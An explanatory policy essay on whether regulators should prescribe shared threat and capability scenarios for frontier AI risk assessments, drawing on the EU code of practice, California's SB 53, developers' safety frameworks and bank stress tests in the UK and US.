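# Should Regulators Mandate Common Reference Scenarios for Frontier AI Risk Assessments?

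## What a common reference scenario is and what it could fix

A common reference scenario is a description of assumed conditions, written by an outside party, that everyone being assessed must use. For years, bank regulators have given each large bank the same hypothetical recession and asked how much money it would lose. This is called a stress test, an estimate of how an institution would fare under a stated set of bad conditions. Regulators could do something similar for frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

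Before releasing a model, frontier AI companies try to work out whether it could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Most have a safety framework, a published policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. But each company mostly assesses its models against its own scenarios, and these differ a great deal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks. The developer Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several describe no attacker at all. If two of these companies each report that a model adds little risk, a reader cannot tell whether the models are alike or the companies imagined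 different attackers. The results lack comparability, because a difference between them could reflect the companies' assumptions rather than the models.

A 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, which Zhang cites, measured the same problem in finance. It compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance records. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ran from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean full agreement. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to rate accounted for 38 percent of the divergence. A shared list of attributes would have removed a good part of the disagreement but left most of it, so it matters how much a rule standardizes.

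### What a rule could hold fixed

The lightest rule specifies only which risks developers must consider. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It requires every signatory to consider four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation) but leaves the scenarios to the developers. Two companies may therefore both assess cyber offence, one with a teenager as the attacker and the other with a foreign intelligence service.

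A stricter rule also fixes the threat scenario, a stated path to harm that specifies who acts, with what resources and model access, against what target, and with what outcome. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Someone still has to choose among many possible paths. When Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combined standard categories of attacker, target and type of attack for cyber offence alone, they got 560 combinations. They narrowed these down based on plausibility and how common they had been in the past, and added a few novel elements for variety. A regulator would have to make a similar selection for all developers.

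A capability scenario is a stated assumption about what AI models can do at a given date. Developers can test a finished model, but a developer deciding today what security it will need in eighteen months has to assume what models will be able to do by then. Two developers with different assumptions will reach different plans even if they agree about every attacker.

A rule can go further and prescribe inputs, meaning single numbers or data series that every assessment must use. Murray and colleagues break a misuse risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from each success. Each of these needs a number, and the choice of number can affect the result more than anything else in the assessment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly worldwide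 cost of cybercrime before any help from AI. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. An assessor free to pick either figure could change the starting point thirtyfold.

Another input, which is easy to overlook, is what the developer compares its model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found developers comparing new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The last two comparisons can mislead, because if each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every assessment can be reassuring while the total risk climbs.

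The strictest rule specifies the calculation that turns inputs into results. Suppose an attacker can get into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each route works 30 percent of the time. Two assessors who agree on these numbers can still report different results. An assessor who models only one route reports a 30 percent chance of entry, while one who models both as independent alternatives reports 51 percent, because the attacker fails only if both routes fail (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

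Each further step removes a source of difference between developers. It also makes any mistake in the rule more serious, because the mistake then affects every company's results.

### Who runs the assessment, and what hangs on the result

A regulator can write the scenario and have the developer, an outside evaluator or its own staff run it. The work can also be split. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Risk Tiers* that government AI safety institutes supply information about the threat landscape while companies test what their models can do. Companies know their models well but have no special insight into how many criminal groups are active. Murray and colleagues also report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. It seems wasteful for every developer to repeat that, and their estimates would differ.

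Reference scenarios can also differ in what depends on the result. The exercise may have no consequences and serve only as a way of learning. The regulator may publish the result so that customers, investors and journalists can compare companies. Or the developer may need a satisfactory result before it can release the model. Under the EU code, the developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. A company that runs its own test when a lucrative release depends on the outcome has both a motive to make the result look better and the means to do it. The same scenario raises much less concern when an outside evaluator runs it only to learn from the result.

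### Scenarios, forecasts, benchmarks and thresholds

People in this area tend to confuse scenarios with forecasts. A forecast states what someone expects to happen. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop from a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". People can therefore learn from a regulator's recession scenario without expecting the recession to happen. By contrast, signatories of the EU code are forecasting when they estimate the date by which they will have a model in a higher risk tier, and events can prove them wrong.

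The line between a scenario and a forecast blurs once probabilities are included. "If fifty groups attack, this much damage follows" is a scenario, but "the expected damage this year is this much" includes a claim about how many groups will attack, even if a regulator supplied the number. Most quantitative proposals for AI are of the second sort, so an input prescribed for them is partly a forecast and can be wrong in the same way.

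A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Anterola and colleagues use the example of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Those scores are comparable if the testing conditions match, and they are important evidence of capability. They don't measure how many people would try such an attack, whom they would target, or how much harm a successful attack would do.

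A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the related term risk tolerance for the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things, however likely or unlikely harm is. A regulator could prescribe either a scenario or a risk threshold without the other. A risk threshold alone is weaker than it looks, because a company that chooses its own assumptions can often choose ones that keep its estimate under the threshold.

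### Two developers and one prescribed number

An invented example shows what a shared input does. Let expected yearly harm be the product of three things:

Expected yearly harm = attempts × uplift in success × loss per success

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing a given harm that comes from access to a model. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, and Anterola and colleagues build their cyber estimates from much the same parts. The example here puts the loss at $50 million for each successful attack. Developer A assumes 100 attempts a year and measures an uplift of 2 percentage points, so it expects two extra successes and $100 million of extra harm. Developer B assumes 10 attempts and measures an uplift of 6 points, so it expects 0.6 extra successes and $30 million of extra harm.

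| | Attempts assumed | Uplift measured | Harm on own assumption | Harm with 50 attempts prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 2 points | $100 million | $50 million |
| Developer B | 10 | 6 points | $30 million | $150 million |

Under the companies' own assumptions, A's model looks more than three times as dangerous as B's. If a regulator prescribes 50 attempts for both, B's model looks three times as dangerous as A's. B's model looked safer before only because B had assumed fewer attackers.

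The reversal does not depend on 50 being the right number of attempts. B's figure is three times A's for any shared number, because that number cancels out of the comparison. But the number does affect whether a model passes a fixed limit. Suppose the regulator bars any model with expected harm above $100 million. Both models pass with 33 attempts or fewer, and both fail with more than 100. The rule allows A and bars B only between those numbers. A wrong number can therefore rank the two models correctly and still let both pass, and no one could detect the error from either company's results.

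Real estimates are uncertain enough for this to matter. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model able to carry out a full network intrusion would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if its makers cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under open public access. That target rests on the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime, whose 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm scales with that baseline, the target would loosen to about 7.5 percent at the low end of the interval and tighten to about 0.75 percent at the high end. Anterola and colleagues present the percentages as illustrative, which seems right.

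A prescribed number can also hide a real difference between developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift: a model can make each attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, and let them reach larger and better defended victims. The formula above, with attempts and losses fixed, captures only the first. Perhaps A assumed 100 attempts because it plans to publish its model for anyone to download, while B will serve only vetted customers. Suppose that without AI there would be 50 attempts a year with a 10 percent success rate, and that A's model raises these to 100 attempts and 12 percent. Harm then rises by $350 million, from $250 million to $600 million, but the prescribed calculation shows an increase of only $50 million. A better rule might prescribe the number of attempts without AI and have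 each developer estimate the increase. This would bring back some of the original problem, because the results would again depend partly on each developer's judgment.

Even if the companies assume the same number of attempts, they may have measured 2 points and 6 points in different ways. In one method, people attempt a harmless version of the attack with and without the model, and testers compare their success. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this threat simulation. Zhang points out that the results depend on the participants, the time allowed and the choice of tasks. If A gave novices an afternoon and B gave computer science graduates a fortnight, they could get these two figures from the same model. The results of automated tests also depend on the test conditions. On the 32-step network attack,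 results improved by up to 59 percent when testers let models process 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text in which models read and write) instead of 10 million. A detailed threat scenario narrows these gaps by specifying whom to recruit and how long to give them. It probably cannot close them, because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, results also change with small differences in how testers word their prompts and set up the software.

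### Comparability, gaming and herding

Banking, climate science, transport planning and insurance have used prescribed scenarios or inputs for years, and three effects are worth looking for in each. The first is comparability, which should improve because, once everyone shares the same assumptions, any remaining difference must come from what was assessed or how it was measured. The second is gaming, which means improving the result of an assessment without reducing the risk it should measure. Gaming becomes easier when the parties know the test in advance, and Ziosi and colleagues already warn of companies gaming the definitions and thresholds in schemes that classify AI systems by risk. The third is herding, in which assessed parties grow alike in methods, exposures or blind spots because they face the same test. Herding is likely because a company that must pass one scenario has less reason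 to search for others. Whoever writes that scenario will have blind spots too, and Murray and colleagues concede that their selection leaned towards attacks that were common in the past.

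## How frontier AI developers and laws choose scenarios today

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now have laws that require frontier developers to address severe risks from their models. The EU's rules name the risks, and California's law also specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but neither specifies which attackers developers should consider.

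### The European code, step by step

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A company can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that doesn't sign the code must comply some other way. The Commission draws on the code when it judges these alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), a report by the AI governance research group GovAI.

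A signatory first identifies the risks. It must include the four that the code specifies and look for others, such as major accidents or threats to democratic processes. When looking for these other risks, it considers past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials can therefore already draw every signatory's attention to the same danger, although signatories only have to consider the information.

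The next step is to write scenarios for each risk. The code's only sentence on this step requires "appropriate" scenarios and says their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". The glossary adds little guidance, defining a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". For biological weapons, one signatory could write a single scenario about a student trying to produce a known pathogen. Another could write ten, including one about a government laboratory designing a new pathogen. The AI Office could object that the single scenario is not enough, but the code has no list of scenarios to check it against.

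The signatory then models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The code requires methods for this that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but signatories gather the inputs themselves from sources such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk but gives no figures.

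Signatories can also choose how to express their risk estimates. They may describe a risk as "moderate", rate it as unlikely but high-impact, or give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. If one company reports a moderate risk and another reports a 1 to 3 percent chance of €500 million in damage, no one can tell which model is more dangerous.

The choice of scenario also affects how hard a company has to test its model. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it better tools or extra training. Under the code, a signatory must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in its scenarios, so a company that considers only amateurs has less to match than one that considers professional hackers. The code limits this problem by also requiring state-of-the-art elicitation whatever the scenario.

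Scenarios also affect outside testing, because a signatory may skip independent external evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

 

To use this exemption, the signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and foresee no materially different risk scenario. A company with a few vague scenarios can meet that last condition more easily than one with many specific scenarios. This gives companies a reason to keep scenarios vague, whether or not any of them has acted on it.

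Finally, the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities. It chooses the size of the margin, which again has to be appropriate.

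### Forecasts of the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the code also requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast is the closest the code comes to a capability scenario, but each developer defines its own tier and estimates the date, whereas a regulator's scenario would specify both the tier and the date.

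Suppose two companies expect identical progress in their models' hacking skills. The first uses five narrow tiers and expects to pass the next one in four months, while the second uses two broad tiers and expects to pass the next one in three years. A reader who saw only the dates would think the first company was moving much faster. The forecasts are more useful for checking how accurately a company predicts its own progress, since the tiers are measurable and the forecast date eventually arrives.

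The code allows signatories to draw on surveys and on estimates they produce with other companies, so a common forecast could emerge without a mandate. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum where signatories meet the AI Office, discussed the forecasting duty on 27 March 2026. The Office may not be able to write a forecast of its own. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking the frontier of AI, and they recommended a foresight unit. A regulator would need a similar unit before it could write capability scenarios for others.

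### The one attacker the code describes

The code does describe one attacker for all signatories. They must protect their models from theft and plan for at least the outside group specified in the European Commission's glossary. The group is comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company it is targeting.

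This covers most of the attributes in Zhang's proposal for describing attackers. The common description is a minimum. A signatory cannot meet the requirement by defending only against a weak attacker, and it must also plan for insiders and any other attackers it expects. The drafters evidently thought one description could serve every company for theft, but they wrote no equivalent for people who misuse a model after its release.

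### What the AI Office can see

Each signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risks. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Office can therefore compare companies' assumptions much better than outsiders can.

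Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Martino Lena argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that are hard to compare and that companies partly set themselves.

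GovAI reports that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Every signatory has to assess biological risk, so naming the risk has not been enough to make the results comparable. GovAI also found that evaluations mostly concern standard public release and less consistently cover other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms. Two companies could agree on the attacker and still reach different results because one assumed an ordinary account and the other privileged access.

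### California and the states that followed it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

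SB 53 is more specific than the EU code about the size of the harm. It covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

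These categories overlap with the EU's less than they seem to. If a criminal directed a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid, the EU's category of cyber offence would clearly apply, because it covers models that make attacks easier for people. California's cyberattack category probably would not, because it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. California also has no counterpart to the EU's category of harmful manipulation. A developer could assess cyber risk more narrowly for California than for Europe and be correct under each law.

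Within California's categories, the developer still decides who the attackers are, how many there are and what help they would have had without the model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, which makes the framework binding. But a company that names a particular attacker and promises a particular test is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that only promises to consider relevant threats.

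New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow California's approach. New York assigns oversight to an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Regulators have long prescribed scenarios in both industries.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Three categories of catastrophic risk |
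| Size of harm | No common figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| People who misuse the model | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| People who try to steal the model | Common minimum, plus others the company expects | Company chooses |
| Inputs such as attacks per year | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| Capability tiers or thresholds | Company defines them | Company defines them |
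| Forecast of the next tier | Required, using the company's own tiers | Not required |

### How far developers' choices differ

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already present across the twelve would score only 52 percent. These scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, and a company may do more in practice than its framework describes.

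One of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic way to look for unknown risks. A regulator's list of scenarios would do little to fill this gap, since it can only contain dangers someone has already thought of. Companies also generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard to tell what their capability thresholds are meant to achieve.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists differences in how developers define their tiers and thresholds. These differences arise even when companies worry about much the same risk, such as biological weapons. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measured the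 help against the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 described a similar person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, but its threshold concerned significant help with both obtaining and deploying a weapon. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set its first threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources, if this would add expected harm on a severe scale. The framework referred to "reference scenarios" for judging the uplift, but these were the company's own, and it did not describe them.

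The same model could reach one of these thresholds and not another. A model that could teach a student to produce a pathogen, but not to spread it, would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, and therefore on how many people would try to cause it, a factor not mentioned in the other two. OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline, so help from every model since then counts as uplift.

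Developers may converge on similar scenarios even without a rule requiring them to. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has written a template for a safety framework under the EU code, with sample risk tiers and scenarios. One sample tier for cyber offence covers models that can carry out attacks autonomously. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this wording and developers can customise it. If many companies used the samples with few changes, their assessments would be easier to compare but would also repeat any omissions in METR's template.

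Some companies' limits also depend on what their competitors do. A "marginal-risk" clause in a safety framework covers cases where a company considers going ahead with a more capable model because a rival has deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026, and that the AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

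To invoke such a clause, a company has to judge its rival's model. Without shared scenarios, it will use its own attackers and numbers. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival has already made the situation dangerous, because that conclusion lets it release its own model.

### The Bank of England's 2027 test

A British regulator, the Bank of England, plans to write a frontier AI scenario, but for financial firms rather than AI developers. The scenario will be part of its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to disruption involving AI, how they restore services such as payments, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

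The Bank of England has reason to worry about this. In a joint statement in May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the Treasury warned that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. Business Quarter reports that 88 percent of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected these capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI is connecting financial firms through common technologies and providers, which could make a single failure spread.

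The test differs considerably from the better-known stress tests of banks' capital. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes it as exploratory. The Bank invites all systemically important firms on rotation, and participation is voluntary. In the 2024 round, participants modelled the effects of hypothetical disruptions, provided data and attended workshops on how they would respond. The Bank then published general findings, including that firms needed to better understand their role in keeping the financial system stable.

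Firms have less reason to game the exercise because each has so little at stake. The results can still affect policy. In the 2022 round, firms considered a disruption that damaged the integrity of data in a retail payments scheme. Based on the results, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its impact tolerance for payments, which is its standard for how much disruption the system can bear.

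The Bank's 2027 test will examine how well firms cope after a disruption. It can therefore improve estimates of the loss from each successful attack, one of the three factors in the previous section's formula. It cannot show how much a particular model raises an attacker's chance of success, which is what the model's developer has to find out.

The two kinds of assessment could still inform each other. If the Bank assumes that an AI model can break into a payment system unaided, while developers assume attackers will need expert help, banks and developers will prepare for different attacks. The Bank already invites institutions it does not regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers, so AI developers could presumably join in the same way. Since July 2026, it has also run a forum in which financial firms with access to advanced models share information with regulators, the Treasury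 and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The Bank is also considering a quite different sort of AI scenario. Its next system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise that covers many kinds of financial firm at once, may be about AI-related turmoil, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank had not decided by October. Its current exercise, on private markets, already assumes that AI companies fall in value. A scenario like that tests whether investors and lenders could survive a crash, and it requires no assumption about whether a model can hack a bank.

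The findings of the 2027 AI test could be out of date by the time firms receive them. The Bank launched its 2026 test, about disruption at a cloud computing provider, in April 2026 and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. If the AI test takes as long, firms will receive its findings in 2028, a year or more after the Bank made its assumptions about AI.

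## US bank stress tests: what happens when firms know the test

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses an annual stress test to decide how much capital each large bank must hold, whereas banks have little at stake in the Bank of England's exploratory exercises. Capital is the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left there as profit, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks often want to hold less of it so they can pay shareholders more. This gives them good reason to study the test closely, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued for the right to see more of it.

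### From one recession to 32 capital requirements

The Fed starts the stress test by writing a hypothetical recession. In the version that the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized in February 2026, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent, and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. All 32 banks in that year's test faced this recession, but their full scenarios were not quite identical. Banks with large trading operations also faced a sudden shock to financial markets, and some had to assume that their largest trading partner defaulted. Goldman Sachs faced both additions, while Ally Financial faced neither.

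The Fed's published guide limits officials' choice of these numbers. Under the guide, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points or to 10 percent, whichever is higher. It stood at about 4.5 percent before the 2026 scenario began, so a 5-point rise would have taken it only to 9.5 percent, and the 10 percent minimum applied. If it had started at 7 percent, the guide would have given a peak of 10 to 12 percent, which is a smaller rise. The test is therefore harshest, relative to current conditions, when the economy is doing well. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who became head of bank supervision in 2022, explains the reason in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In good times borrowers look more resilient than they are, and a model can badly understate how many will default when the economy weakens.

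Next, the Fed estimates how the recession would affect each bank. The banks submit detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed uses its own models to project their losses and revenue over two years. This is close to the strictest kind of rule described in the first section, because the Fed fixes the calculation as well as the scenario. The larger banks also run the recession through their own models, but their capital requirements depend on the Fed's estimates.

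The main result is the lowest level that each bank's capital ratio reaches during the recession. This ratio is the bank's capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Fed publishes it each June, together with the bank's projected losses and revenue. It then uses the result to set an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer, for which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives this formula:

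Stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12 percent and falls to 9 percent in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.5 percent. If those assets come to $1 trillion, the bank must hold $35 billion on top of its other capital requirements, and cutting its projected fall by half a percentage point would free $5 billion. The buffer cannot go below 2.5 percent, so a bank whose formula gives 1.8 percent would not lower its buffer by getting a better result.

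### What the 2009 test achieved

The first US test took place in 2009, during the financial crisis. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls that large banks could not credibly answer questions about their mortgage losses, so investors assumed the worst. Officials tested the 19 institutions they considered most important to the financial system. They assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected, with another severe fall in house prices, and estimated a range of loss rates for each type of loan. They also checked the banks' own data and assumptions. In May they published the results for each bank. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion.

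Nine of those ten raised the money from private sources within the six-month deadline. Bank shares recovered, and the price of insurance against a large bank defaulting returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. The comparable results probably helped, because investors who had distrusted all the banks could now tell which ones needed more capital and how much.

The government was also prepared to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it, and had already put just under $190 billion into 18 of the 19 institutions. Barr says this backstop played a big role in the test's success. Without it, publishing that a bank was billions of dollars short might have caused a panic. The banks also had no earlier test to learn from in 2009, but that changed once the Fed began to run the test every year.

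### How banks learned to prepare

From 2011, the Fed combined its annual test with a review of how well each bank planned its capital. Officials could restrict a bank's payments to shareholders if they judged its planning poor, even if its test results were good enough. Banks complained that these judgments were subjective and the requirements hard to predict. In 2020 the Fed responded by dropping this power and introducing the stress capital buffer. Barr thinks this made the test less useful, because officials could take less account of what was unusual about each bank.

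By then some banks had found a way to improve their results. In the late 2010s they bought "macro hedges", contracts that pay out in a deep recession. Investors thought a recession as bad as the one in the Fed's scenario was extremely unlikely, so they sold this protection cheaply. A bank could buy a short-term contract and count the payout against its projected losses. According to Barr, this reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the hedges would have done little for the banks in a real recession, because they would have had to keep renewing the contracts, and the price would have become prohibitive as the economy got worse.

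The banks could do this without the Fed's equations, because they only had to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession. Keeping the models secret therefore cannot stop every kind of gaming if the scenario is predictable. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. Barr does not name the banks or say how many there were, so his account is better evidence that gaming can benefit banks than that it was common.

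### The dispute over disclosure

Before 2025, the Fed published its final scenario by 15 February each year, described its models in general terms and phased in major model changes over two years. The trade associations that sued in December 2024 argued that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios as proposals and seek public comment before using them. The test sets binding requirements, and US agencies normally have to seek comment before they impose binding rules. The 2020 reform, which followed requests from banks for a more predictable system, had strengthened this argument by turning each bank's result directly into a capital requirement.

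The Fed had announced that same month that it would make the test more transparent, partly to avoid litigation. In October 2025 it issued a detailed proposal to publish full documentation of its models every year and to seek comment on the scenarios and any material change to the models. The Federal Reserve (2025) also proposed guides for seven more variables in the scenario.

The guide for share prices is so exact that anyone who can look up a share index could work out the fall in the scenario before the Fed publishes anything. After a year in which shares have risen, they fall in the scenario by 50 percent plus half of that rise, up to a maximum of 60 percent. A 16 percent rise would produce a fall of 58 percent, the figure in the final 2026 scenario. The guide has the advantage of making the test harsher after a boom, but it also makes the scenario easier to prepare for.

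Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, supports disclosure mainly because she thinks it is fair. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) argues that banks should be able to understand and challenge a calculation that decides how much capital they need. She says secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan and may leave their capital requirements out of line with their actual risks. She also criticizes the Fed for knowing about these complaints for years and acting only when a lawsuit was inevitable.

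She and another governor, Christopher Waller, expect public feedback to improve the models. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that disclosure would build confidence in the fairness of the process. The Fed also argues in its proposal that if banks know how much capital each line of business will require, they can plan further ahead and may lend more to households and companies.

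Barr voted against the proposal. He thinks banks that can see the models will buy more of the assets whose risks the models understate. They could also make temporary changes to their balance sheets before a test, as they did with the macro hedges. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) criticizes the Fed for acknowledging that gaming would increase without trying to estimate how much it would lower capital. He also points out that if disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the Fed could make a published model secret again only by changing it materially.

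Barr expects the comments to be one-sided too. Banks have good reason to object when a model overstates their losses, but no reason to point out when it understates them. If the Fed keeps correcting only the errors that banks report, the test will get easier over time even if each correction is right. Suppose a model has five errors that raise projected losses and five that lower them by the same amount, so that they cancel out. If the Fed fixes only the first five, the model will understate losses.

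His other main worry is that the test will stop adapting. Banks keep inventing products, and the Fed has to adjust its models to cover the new risks. Under the proposal, each material change would need public comment. Barr doubts the Fed has enough staff to publish everything, answer the comments and still run the test on time. He also thinks banks will put less effort into their own risk management if they can simply follow the Fed's models. Doing so may also lead them to crowd into the same assets.

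The October package included changes to the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion in extra projected capital. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

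### Who commented on the 2026 scenarios

The Fed tried out the new procedure before adopting it. It published its draft scenarios for 2026 on 24 October 2025 and gave the public until 1 December to respond. It received five comments, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026).

Flowers (2025) wrote on behalf of six trade associations, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, which represents securities firms. The associations welcomed the publication of the scenarios but still had questions about the Fed's discretion, according to SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions* (2025). Kelleher (2025), the president of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed letting banks comment at all. A third commenter asked why the deadline was so short,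 and another called the invitation to comment logical and welcome. Davis (2025) found that a published equation had a plus sign where it should have had a minus.

This small sample offers some evidence on both sides' predictions. Davis was right about the sign, but the mistake was only in the published document, and the model the Fed ran was correct. Another comment pointed out that economic output fell by 4.8 percent in the scenario, while the published model seemed to imply a fall of about 4.1 percent. The Fed responded by publishing details it had left out. It also conceded that a different method for one variable, a measure of expected swings in share prices, might fit the historical data well, but it kept its own. So the comments improved the Fed's explanations more than its models, at least in this first round.

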